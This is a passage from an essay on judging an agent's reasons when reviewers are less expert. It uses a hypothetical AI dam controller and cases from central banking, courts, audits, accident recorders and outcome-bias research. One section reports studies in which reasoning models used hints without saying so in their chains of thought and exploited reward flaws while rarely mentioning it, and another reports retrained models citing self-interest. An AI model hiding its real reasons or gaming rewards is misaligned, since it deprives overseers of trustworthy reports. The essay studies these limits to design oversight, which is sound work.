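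Holst and Molander test whether their proposals are realistic by comparing them with the European Commission's written rules for using expert advice. The Commission already tells its experts to cite their evidence and point out remaining uncertainty, and it warns them that a conflict of interest may exclude them. It also asks for variety among experts, but gives nationality and interest the same weight as scientific approach, which Holst and Molander would put first. Hydrologists from three countries who learned the same model would satisfy a nationality rule and still miss the same flaws. Holst and Molander acknowledge that the Commission's practice may differ from its written rules.

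Holst and Molander also admit that the original problem returns whenever lay people sit among the questioners, because those people have little ability to assess the answers. Research they cite even suggests that non-experts pay less attention to the quality of an argument when an expert presents it, because they assume that she knows what she is talking about. Lay people also have difficulty judging disagreements among experts. Two hydrologists may differ because the data support both views or because one of them has been careless, and the council needs to know which. Holst and Molander conclude that institutions can reduce the gap between experts and the public but cannot remove it.

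### The European Central Bank and its reviewers

In some fields, almost everyone competent to review an institution has ties to it. Heldt and Herzog (2021), in *The Limits of Transparency*, argue that this is true of the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro. They identify three obstacles to holding the bank to account. Its work is specialised, so outsiders lack the knowledge to judge it. Its economists write in jargon that makes this knowledge inaccessible. And the outsiders who understand the work are often too close to the bank to be impartial.

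Heldt and Herzog quote O'Neill on the third obstacle. She cites an old saying that nobody both knows enough to judge and can judge fairly. She thinks the saying exaggerates, but writes that "the tension between informed and independent judgement is real". A reviewer learns how a central bank works by spending time with central bankers, and may come to share their assumptions and want their approval.

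Economists' careers can tie them to central banks. Heldt and Herzog cite Peter Dietsch and colleagues, who counted articles in journals that focus on macroeconomics and found that an average of 39% between 2006 and 2015 had at least one author from a central bank. University economists may also depend on central banks for data, or hope to work for one. Economists at private banks understand monetary policy too, but their employers have their own interests, and these economists have often had the same education. A council or parliament should therefore hesitate to count economists' agreement as many separate opinions, though none of this shows that any particular economist has held back criticism.

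Heldt and Herzog think laypeople can rely on experts under certain conditions. One is that the two share an agenda, as when voters trust a central banker whom their own party appointed. Another is translation through chains of overlapping understanding, an idea they take from the political philosopher Thomas Christiano. A monetary economist can explain a model to an economist in another field, who can explain the main point to a specialised journalist, who can explain it to readers. Each person only has to understand their neighbour in the chain. But a criticism can get lost on the way. If each of four people passes it on correctly 90% of the time, it arrives intact in about 66% of cases.

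Heldt and Herzog find that the condition most lacking at the ECB is "competent antagonism", which is criticism from people who know enough to find real faults and have a reason to look for them. Such critics usually explain what is wrong and what the institution could have done instead. The ECB has opened a dialogue in which its president answers young people's questions from social media. They do not count this as competent antagonism, because young people are rarely in a position to challenge monetary policy.

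The European Parliament can question the European Central Bank but not punish it, and Heldt and Herzog infer that its members have no incentive to scrutinise the bank. That seems too strong, since they also report that members had a strong incentive to demand answers at the height of the euro crisis. A better example of antagonism came from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. It demanded that the bank explain whether its bond purchases were proportionate, given their effects on the wider economy, though there was dispute over whether the court had exceeded its own powers. The judges were not economists, but they were competent to ask whether an institution had weighed its aims against the side effects and stayed within its powers.

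Heldt and Herzog propose an advisory board independent of the central bank. Most of its members would be experts nominated by civil society organisations, some from monetary policy and others from fields it affects, such as consumer protection. Members would serve limited terms. They could discuss confidential matters with the bank in private, to avoid disturbing financial markets, and explain other matters to the public. The board's powers might range from giving advice to vetoing decisions in certain areas.

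Nobody has tried this board at the ECB, and its design does not fully resolve the tension O'Neill describes. Members from monetary policy would come from the community whose closeness caused the problem, while members from other fields would know less. Limited terms make it harder for the bank to win members over gradually, but a member whose term is ending needs another job, which the bank might offer. A ban on working for the bank afterwards would help, though it would deter some good candidates. Mixing members from different fields could still be useful, because a consumer economist who misses more flaws than a monetary economist may notice some that all the monetary economists overlooked.

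### Who can say what the experts agree on?

Edward Cheng, a law professor, thinks courts should stop asking lay people to choose between experts' arguments. *The Consensus Rule* (2022) argues that judges, who screen expert testimony, and jurors, who weigh it, both need expertise that takes years to acquire. They can try to learn enough to decide for themselves, or they can defer. Cheng thinks a trial is too short for them to learn enough, and that learning a little is dangerous because it makes people too confident to defer.

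Cheng's example is a 1996 case about a man who had a heart attack while wearing a nicotine patch. A former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago was ready to testify that the patch had caused it. The trial judge excluded his testimony, and an appeal court agreed in an opinion by Richard Posner, a former law professor, who criticised the cardiologist's reasoning. Cheng finds it "utterly bizarre" for a law professor to correct a medical professor about medicine. But Cheng's own rule would not have let the cardiologist settle the matter either, because the court would have asked what the relevant specialists believed as a group.

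Under the consensus rule, the court must treat a fact as established if the relevant scientific community believes it. Cheng thinks jurors are competent to say what the community believes, even when witnesses contradict each other about it. Where scientists are divided, the jury would have to decide the scientific question as it does now, and he accepts that it may do no better than a coin flip. He also concedes that the rule is somewhat conservative, since it excludes new ideas that most scientists do not yet hold.

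Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, support deferring to scientific consensus but doubt that jurors can identify it. Most people know that doctors consider smoking harmful, but in a contested case each side would call experts to testify that the consensus supported its position. A juror would have to decide which experts to trust, with no experience of how scientists in that field work or argue.

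Caudill and colleagues would have the judge decide whether a field has reached a consensus. At a pretrial hearing, witnesses who know the field would testify about how far its members agree. These witnesses could be scientists, or social scientists who study how scientists reach agreement. If the judge found a consensus, she would instruct the jury to follow it; otherwise, the present rules would apply. In a separate reply to Cheng, Evans suggests that judges could use the same kind of reasoning to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves.

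The disagreement is about what judges learn from experience. Jurors usually serve once, while judges see experts from many fields. Cheng doubts that this helps much, since a judge with a general caseload is unlikely to meet the same scientific issue twice. Caudill and colleagues reply, in effect, that a judge doesn't need to, because whether scientists agree is a question about people and takes much the same form in toxicology as in hydrology. A judge could therefore learn to distinguish between mainstream, respectable minority and fringe work.

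This is plausible, but practice improves judgement mainly when people find out about their mistakes. An appeal court may tell a judge that she misread the law, but nobody routinely tells her ten years later that the consensus she found did not exist. Caudill and colleagues draw on a study of Finnish judges in medical disputes and join Cheng in calling for research on how judges and witnesses would perform under a consensus rule.

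Critics have also asked which community's judgment should count. In a case about a drug and heart attacks, cardiologists and epidemiologists might disagree, so the choice of community could decide the result. Caudill and colleagues answer that arguing about which community to choose need not take longer than arguing about the science. They also note that companies that sponsor research in their own industry may corrupt the consensus, which would lead a whole field to miss the same problems.

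The consensus rule would help the town council settle general questions better than particular ones. Hydrologists may well agree that rain on melting snow can fill a reservoir within two days, but they will have no collective view about whether one dam should have opened its gates on one night in April. Somebody still has to apply what they agree on to the controller's data, and the council cannot learn the result by asking what most hydrologists believe.

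### What an auditor has to judge

An accountant who signs off a company's accounts has checked whether they fairly represent its finances, and may still think its latest acquisition was a mistake. Audits are often this narrow, but when a company announces that it has passed one, the public may assume that somebody competent approved its decisions.

An auditor of the dam's controller could do any of three jobs. She could audit procedures, checking that the company tested each new version of the software before installing it and kept a log of every release. She could audit results, running the controller on records of past floods and counting how often the reservoir overflowed. Or she could audit reasons, working out whether the explanation for the April release was sound and whether the controller had acted on it. Only the last supplies the judgement the council cannot make for itself. It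 is also the most demanding, because the auditor needs the data from that night, access to the controller and time to consider alternatives.

The council should therefore read the auditor's instructions before it reads her conclusion, which it can do without knowing any hydrology. If her instructions do not mention the reasons for individual releases, her approval is at most weak evidence about those reasons, based only on the fact that a careful company makes fewer mistakes.

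O'Neill describes what can happen when auditors measure what is easy to measure. School league tables that count high exam marks treat all subjects as equivalent, which many people doubt, and staff who must tick boxes end up "watching the boxes and not the patient". She also observes that public trust, as measured by polls, generally fell over the decades in which governments strengthened accountability, and she suspects that they chose the wrong remedy. The timing alone cannot show that the remedy was wrong, because scandals may have both reduced trust and led governments to demand more audits. O'Neill also grants that in some cases the cause was malpractice or incompetence.

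### Who judges the reviewers?

If the council needs a hydrologist to judge the controller, it may seem to need a second to judge the first, and a third to judge the second. In Holst and Molander's account of such a chain, a layperson who asks for a second opinion stops relying on one expert and starts relying on that expert's colleagues, and in the end on the whole profession. The layperson then needs grounds for trusting the profession.

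The regress can end because the task changes along the way, so each judge need not be more expert than the person judged. The hydrologist judges a melt estimate, while the council judges whether she took money from the company, saw all the data and answered the company's objections. The council may do this imperfectly, but it does not need a better hydrologist to do it. The chain can also form a loop, as in Bendor and Swistak's review cycles, so that the specialists who review the controller answer to the amateurs who hired them.

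The council could also test its reviewers by giving them explanations for 20 releases at other dams that engineers have since agreed were mistakes, mixed with explanations for sound ones. A hydrologist who misses 20% of flaws should catch about 16 of the 20, and one who approves nearly everything will catch about two. Any councillor can count the results. The hydrologists must not recognise the cases, and the council must also count how many sound releases they reject, since a reviewer who condemned everything would catch all 20.

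If the whole profession has a blind spot, engineers will not have recognised the mistakes it causes, so such a test will omit the cases where the council most needs help. Some of these mistakes will come to light when a dam overflows, but others will be put down to bad luck. Testing therefore answers the objection for individual reviewers, but the council still depends on the profession to find its own errors. The example of central banking suggests checking first whether the profession depends on the agent for its data and jobs.

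### An agent without human peers

All these arrangements assume that somebody can follow the agent's reasoning. Other surgeons can usually follow a human surgeon's reasoning, but an AI system that reasons better than any person in its field might have no competent human reviewer to serve as the first link in the chain of overlapping understanding.

Caudill and colleagues use the term "downward discrimination" for one expert's judgement of another, which they say is reliable only if the judge is the more expert of the two. Taken strictly, this would mean that equals cannot reliably review each other, but scientists do so constantly and find real errors. They can do this because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Few people could say offhand which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to give 8,633, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 89 and 97 do.

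Some of the controller's reasoning might be easier to check than to produce. If it proposes to let out half the water over four days, an engineer who would never have thought of that plan can add up the inflow and outflow and see whether the reservoir stays below its limit. She will find it much harder to confirm that no other plan would have spared more farmland, because she would have to search for better plans. So a less capable reviewer may be able to show that a decision was safe but not that it was the best one.

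Several reviewers could divide the work, with one checking the snow data, another the rain forecast and a third the capacity of the spillway. This extends human review to reasoning that no single person could check, as long as the reasoning can be divided into parts that people understand. It fails if the decision depends on how thousands of readings combine, because every part may then look correct while the whole is wrong. Other AI systems might be able to review the whole, but systems built in similar ways may miss similar errors, and the council would have to judge those systems too.

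Where neither checking nor dividing works, human reviewers can still audit the company's procedures and the controller's results, but nobody can yet judge the controller's reasons on the council's behalf. Hydrologists who cannot follow the controller's reasoning in the week after a flood might be able to with another year and better tools, if the company has kept the data.

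## The view that reasons can be judged later, from records

On this view, accountability requires only that someone can assess the agent's reasons at some time, so the company's duty now is to preserve a record of them. If hydrologists can't follow the controller's reasoning in the week after a flood, the council can postpone its verdict until someone can. People who hold this view can accept claim (c), that a verdict is unjustified without a competent evaluator, because they don't ask the council for a verdict yet.

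Waiting helps because investigators can spend months on a decision that the controller made in a second. They may also get better tools, or see fifty more releases and notice a pattern that no single release would reveal. But they need records, because by then the snow will have melted and the company will have replaced its software.

### What to record, and when

Air accident investigators rely on flight data recorders because a crew may not survive to explain what it did. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). As *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it, the device would record all relevant data, including the internal states of the component that does the robot's ethical reasoning. An investigator could use the sequence of those states before an accident to discover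 "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

This view is most plausible for a robot that applies written rules, because an investigator can match each state to a rule. A neural network's internal state is a long list of numbers. Having a perfect copy of the list is not enough to know what the numbers mean, and only preserves the chance that someone will work this out later.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into a draft open standard. The recorder securely logs sensor data, movements and control decisions, for use after near misses as well as accidents. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a robotic frame worn on a volunteer's upper body. Other volunteers interviewed the people involved and used their testimony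 and the recorder's data to try to establish what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. Such role-play can show that a procedure is workable, but not how often it would find the true cause of a real accident.

For the dam, records that would help investigators answer those questions might look like this:

| Record | When to make it | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, water and weather readings, and commands to the gates | As they occur | An automatic recorder |
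| The options the controller compared, with its score for each | Before the gates open | An automatic recorder |
| A written explanation | Before anyone knows whether fields flooded | The controller |
| A working copy of the software, with its settings and instructions | At every change | The company, with a second copy outside its control |
| What operators and farmers saw and did | Within days | Investigators, by interview |

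The recorder has to run every night because nobody knows in advance which release will matter. If the company chose what to keep after a flood, it might discard records that reflect badly on it. The company could also publish a hash of each night's log, as in the method of Kroll and colleagues, so that outsiders could detect any later change.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) cites the international rules for air accident investigation, which make prevention the sole aim and exclude blame. Pilots who don't fear punishment are more willing to admit mistakes, which improves the record. But such an investigation provides only part of what Bovens means by accountability. Another body would have to decide whether the dam company should face consequences, and operators might say less if they expected that body to use their interviews.

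### Why courts disregard reasons that arrive late

A record made at the time also fixes which reasons the agent must later defend. American courts have insisted on this since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The managers of a utility company had bought some of its shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought earlier court decisions forbade such purchases.

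The Supreme Court found that the decisions did not forbid such purchases. The SEC also argued in court that its own experience showed their dangers. That might have been a good reason, but the agency had not relied on it when it acted, so the Court refused to uphold the order on that ground. The SEC then reissued the order for that reason, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

The rule is meant to ensure that the right body weighs the reasons, though it can look like a formality because the managers gained only a delay. Congress had given this judgement to the SEC, so if judges uphold an order for a reason the agency never adopted, nobody with authority to weigh that reason has done so.

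The Court applied the rule in a case that affected many more people, *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department's acting head, Elaine Duke, ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. Her reason was that the attorney general considered it unlawful. After a lower court found her explanation inadequate, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, left the decision in place and wrote a memo that added policy reasons. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused to consider the added reasons because they were not the grounds for the original decision. To rely on them, the department had to make a new decision.

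Chief Justice John Roberts argued that people affected by a decision need to know its grounds in time to respond, and that critics and courts should not have to contend with reasons that keep changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that the rule was meant for arguments that lawyers invent during a lawsuit, whereas Nielsen was head of the department and had given its official explanation. His objection has some force, since Nielsen, unlike the SEC's lawyers, had authority to weigh the reasons. But she was defending a decision already made, and she knew which criticisms she had to answer.

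Reasons given later are also easier to get past a reviewer. Suppose each justification the dam company offers has a 10% chance of passing a hydrologist's checks if the release was unsound and a 90% chance if it was sound. If the company must rely on what the controller wrote on the night, a sound release is 80 percentage points more likely to pass than an unsound one. If the company can privately try out 20 independent justifications and submit one that works, an unsound release passes with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, and a sound one passes almost every time. The gap shrinks to about 12 points, although the hydrologist checks each justification as well as before.

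Caputo complains that an agency that expects a court to read its record may write it with the court in mind. Holding an agent to the reasons it first gave prevents it from replacing them later, but those may never have been its real reasons.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

Researchers can rerun an AI model's decision with one consideration removed, which nobody can do with a minister's. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt. One hint was a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. Another gave the answer along with a statement that the model had obtained it through unauthorised access. If a model switched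 to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked its chain of thought for any mention of this influence.

On average across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

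In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Both models date from early 2025, and companies have since replaced them. The questions were also easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing anything about it. A model that needs its written steps to get through a long calculation may be less able to leave things out of them. Later results are somewhat better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) finds that reasoning models are generally more faithful than others but "still not entirely faithful". Researchers can also detect unfaithfulness without planted hints, for example when a model argues for the same answer to two questions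 that can't both have that answer.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one that found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, although it tested only one kind of hint on one set of questions. Another found that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families. A third suggests that a model's internal drafts may be more faithful than the answer people see, so whoever keeps the records should keep the drafts too.

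For the dam, suppose that electricity prices drive 10% of the controller's releases, and that its log mentions the price in a quarter of those cases and never otherwise. If the log for the April flood doesn't mention the price, the chance that the price drove the release is

0.1 × 0.75 / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%, hardly lower than before anyone read the log. Many logs together are more informative. If the controller had made ten releases because of the price, the chance that at least one log mentioned it would be about 94%, provided the omissions were independent.

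Investigators could learn more by using the Anthropic researchers' method. They could run the saved software on that night's data with a lower electricity price and see whether the gates stayed shut. A working copy of the controller may therefore be more useful than its explanation. Investigators would need to repeat the test many times if the software's choices varied at random, and they could find only the influences they thought to test.

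The copy must include the system's instructions, because these can change the reasons it gives. Nguyen and colleagues further trained two versions of each of three fairly small models, Llama, Qwen and Pixtral. One version learned to follow everyday moral rules, and the other learned self-interested reversals of them. The researchers then posed 100 dilemmas. In some, an AI system in a personnel office found that a favoured candidate had been chosen over a better one. Two researchers classified the explanations in a sample of 180 responses per model without knowing which version had produced them.

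Before the extra training, about 40% of Llama's explanations cited safety rules or professional limits, and another 40% cited moral principles. After training on the reversed rules, 85% cited self-interest, such as protecting a reputation. Pixtral shifted in the same direction, to about 65%, though some of its answers were incoherent. Qwen shifted less, and about 70% of its explanations still cited moral principles. Prompting the retrained Llama to be honest and fair raised its share of moral explanations to 100%. Prompting the original Llama to do the opposite made 85% of its explanations self-interested.

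On a separate set of 1,819 test cases, 63% of the retrained Llama's responses were wrong but internally consistent. A layperson looking for contradictions would have missed these. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping a system's explanations as testimony, along with a record of its training and prompts. In their experiments, the explanations revealed the effect of the training, since the models openly cited self-interest. A system with a motive to hide such reasons might disclose less. The explanations were also short, and all the dilemmas came from two basic scenarios, so the percentages may not apply to an agent that works on a task for days.

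### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

People have sometimes come to understand a machine's reasons years later. AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players did not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

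They did not ask AlphaZero to explain itself. At each move the program considers many continuations, and its network represents every position as a list of numbers, *z*. The researchers searched for another list, *v*, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ comes from the continuation the program chose and *z*⁻ from one it rejected. If *v* meets this condition, it picks out something that the chosen line had at least as much of as the rejected one. The researchers treated each *v* as a candidate concept.

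They then tested whether an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. A test of whether each concept was absent from human games removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 of every thousand candidates. People might still be able to understand the removed concepts, since some were already familiar or applied to only one position.

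Each grandmaster tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

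In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, waited for Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen. The same sacrifice would have lost the game if the pawn had stayed at home. A spectator who saw only the bishop go out and come back would not have known there was a reason for the extra move.

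The evidence is limited. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and note that some puzzles may have been harder than others and that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program, and grandmasters who learned well from it would also have learned any consistent weakness it had. Learning to make the same choice is also not quite the same as judging the reason for it, and the grandmasters saw examples of the concepts but no written statement of them.

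Chess also makes later judgement unusually easy, because anyone can set up the exact position and play it out again. The researchers had the program itself, but they still needed some of the world's best players, more than seven years after AlphaZero appeared. Hydrologists would need very good records from the dam to have a comparable chance.

### Knowing how it turned out

A later investigator knows more than the agent did, including how the decision turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested how knowing the outcome affects people's judgements of a decision. In their first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and lengthen his life but carried an 8% risk of killing him. The students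 gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across all matched cases in that experiment, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70 points. The last eight students were asked whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also shown the bias.

In a later experiment, students imagined that another student was choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The other student drew first from the unknown deck and then from the half-red deck. In one version both cards were red, and in another both were black.

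Switching decks made more sense after a black card, a sign that the unknown deck held few red ones. Of the 29 people who read about two wins, 13 became more willing to let this student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. People generally trusted the student more after reading about two wins, even though the student's choice was worse in that version.

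Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The effect was larger, at 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. Among people who said the outcome should not count, the effect was still 0.64 standard deviations.

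Baron and Hershey point out that if an evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker might lie about it. A complete record of the night's snow and weather data removes most of this reason to consider the flood. It does not remove the bias, because participants in these experiments showed it even though they had all the relevant information. Baron and Hershey suggest reanalysing decisions from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. The council could enforce this by giving a hydrologist the log only up to when the gates opened, mixed with logs from other nights, and not telling her which releases flooded fields.

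Outcomes also affect which decisions get investigated. Baron and Hershey remark that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Suppose again that 70% of sound releases and 40% of unsound ones turn out well. Out of 80 sound and 20 unsound releases, 24 sound and 12 unsound ones would turn out badly. An inquiry into every bad outcome would examine twice as many sound releases as unsound ones and miss the other 8 unsound releases. Choosing releases for review at random would avoid selecting them by outcome, but only if the company had kept records of the nights when nothing went wrong.

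### Harm that cannot wait, and a gap that widens

Suppose the controller keeps the gates shut too long, the dam fails, and ten years later investigators with better tools show that the controller's reasons were unsound. Their finding may save other towns, but it doesn't help the people who drowned, and the company may have gone bankrupt by then. Where harm is irreversible, somebody has to judge the reasons before the agent acts or limit what the agent may do. Both would be control rather than accountability in Bovens's sense. Waiting for permission can also be dangerous, because a reservoir may overflow while the council looks for a hydrologist to judge the reasons. Judging reasons later is therefore most useful for decisions that people can correct or that an agent will make again.

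The competence gap may also grow while investigators study an act, but they may still catch up, because the agent's reasons for that act do not change afterward. To judge a release from 2026, they only need to match the 2026 controller, even if later controllers are far more capable. However, as the gap widens, investigators take longer to become able to judge each new decision. Suppose agents and investigators start at the same level of ability, agents gain two levels a year and investigators gain one. Investigators can then judge an act from year 5 in year 10, but they cannot judge an act from year 20 until year 40. If investigators can never get past level 30, they will never be able to judge the reasons for acts that required more ability than that, which in this example includes everything agents do at their full ability after year 15.

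Better tools could raise the limit, and AI systems could do some of the reading. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used transcripts to reconstruct the agents' reasons after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

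According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a full investigation of misbehaviour by an AI agent should establish how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people. It should also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. This could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower initial inquiries that would give the public basic facts sooner. A town council could likewise ask for the gate times and weather readings within days and leave the melt model for later.

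### Does an unread record count?

Even if the company keeps perfect records, it may not be accountable yet if nobody has been able to judge them. A taxpayer who keeps receipts is accountable to a tax office that never asks to see them, because the office could understand the receipts if it asked. There may be nobody yet who can understand the controller's reasons, and there may never be.

Bovens's definition of accountability requires a forum, which helps to distinguish accountability from record-keeping. A company that locks its logs in a vault for whoever may someday understand them has no forum and is only preserving records. Suppose instead that a dam regulator has the right to open the logs, can call the company's managers to explain them, and can still impose a penalty ten years later. The company is then already accountable to the regulator, although the judgement will come later.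 This answers the sceptic only if there is a real prospect that the regulator will come to understand the logs. Otherwise, its power to pass judgement is no better than the council's.

Delayed judgement can also influence the company today. Suppose an unsound release still earns it $100,000, and a regulator with 80 points of discriminating power examines one release in ten, a decade later. If the company discounts future losses at 5% a year, a penalty of about $2 million is enough to cancel the gain. The council with 5 points of discriminating power needed a penalty of about the same size, but its mistakes cost the company an average of $200,000 per sound release. The regulator's mistakes cost an average of about $12,500 in today's money, so a competent judge can do far less damage than an incompetent one, even if it decides much later. The calculation fails if the company expects to have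 closed by then or expects the regulator never to understand the logs.

The council could guard against both by making the company pay a deposit and setting a date for the review. If the regulator still couldn't judge the controller's reasons by then, the company would lose its permit for early releases, even if every release had been sound. That would be unfair if the reasons were good but hydrologists couldn't understand them yet, but it would give the company a reason to build a controller whose reasons they could eventually follow. Without a date, the company could keep promising that somebody would eventually understand its records.

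## Can a less able judge tell good reasons from bad?

If a town council could tell sound explanations from unsound ones by itself, it would not need a visiting hydrologist or a ten-year wait. How well unqualified judges do is partly an empirical question. Psychologists have studied jurors and judges, computer scientists have worked out what a weak judge could learn in principle, and AI researchers have begun running experiments in which powerful systems argue before people or weaker systems.

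### Judges and jurors with scientific evidence

In an experiment by N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks, mock jurors watched a videotaped trial about whether a company's product had caused lung disease. Some jurors heard an expert witness present a properly designed experiment on the product, and others heard about one with a basic defect, such as a failure to rule out other causes. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) reports that untrained jurors could not distinguish the sound experiment from any of the defective ones.

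Other jurors in the experiment first had a short lesson on what it takes to show that one thing causes another. They judged the research better, and their verdicts reflected this. The lesson did not mention the case, so a council could take a similar one before the flood season. In another study, however, people from a county jury pool struggled to infer from a simple table of figures whether exposure to a substance had caused an illness, and none of an epidemiologist's explanations helped them.

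Jurors who can't assess the research may look at the witness instead. Hans and Saks cite evidence that laypeople can be insensitive to whether anyone has tested a claim, and rely more on the witness's background and experience. At Cameron Todd Willingham's trial for the murder of his children, fire experts testified that marks in his burnt house proved arson. Nobody had tested whether such marks distinguish arson from accidental fires. The judge admitted the testimony, the jury convicted him, and he was executed in 2004. Tests later showed that the marks did not prove arson. Because the experts were mistaken too, a jury of fire experts might also have convicted him.

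Judges have much more practice than jurors but not much more scientific training. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a finding that only 7.35% of US federal judges majored in science or technology at college. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993, federal judges have had to check that expert testimony rests on valid methods, and many states have adopted the same approach. Judges may ask whether the theory can be tested and proved false, how often the method gives wrong results, whether other scientists have reviewed it, and whether the field accepts it.

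Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges about these criteria. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability or error rates. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, describe the result as considerable confusion about how to apply the new standards. In their own surveys, they found that federal judges were more likely to limit or exclude expert testimony in 1998 than in 1991. This shows that judges had become stricter, but not that they had become better at telling sound testimony from unsound, because they could have rejected more of both.

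Studies of real trials are more encouraging. Researchers have asked judges to record the verdict they would have given in cases that a jury decided. In the best-known study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. But if judge and jury each convicted 80% of defendants at random, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Judges may also agree with jurors because they make the same scientific mistakes. Medical cases provide a better comparison, because neutral doctors have assessed some of them in confidence. Hans and Saks report that these doctors generally agreed with the juries.

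These findings are compatible with the experiment on lung disease, because the outcome of many technical cases doesn't depend on the technical question. The sociologist Richard Lempert described a trade secrets trial in which complicated chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors. All but one still favoured a sensible verdict, since a fair result did not require a chemist's understanding. The council could likewise judge well whether the dam company should have warned the farmers, and still be unable to judge the melt estimate.

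Knowing more science does not make people impartial. Hans describes an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and reading both moved the groups further apart. In research on climate change, people who knew more science assessed the evidence with more bias. A councillor who farms in the valley might therefore learn some hydrology and use it mainly to find fault with the company.

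### A test that bluffing cannot pass

Jurors mostly have to listen, but a judge who can choose the questions and keep part of the answer secret may do much better. Theoretical computer scientists study this situation as interactive proofs, in which a weak judge questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust.

A standard example uses graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if you can slide the dots of one around, with the lines still attached, until it looks like the other. A ring of six dots and a pair of separate triangles both have six dots and six lines, with two lines at every dot, but sliding the dots can't turn one into the other. This is easy to see with six dots, but with thousands, the judge may be unable to tell whether two graphs are the same.

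Suppose a prover claims that two large graphs, A and B, are different. The judge can test the claim as follows.

1. The judge secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. The judge scrambles the dots of the chosen graph at random and shows the prover the result.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The judge repeats the test with a new toss and a new scramble.

If the graphs really differ, the scrambled copy matches only one of them, and a prover who can compare graphs will always give the right answer. If they are the same, a scrambled copy of A is indistinguishable from a scrambled copy of B. However clever the prover is, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. Its chance of surviving 20 rounds is

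(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

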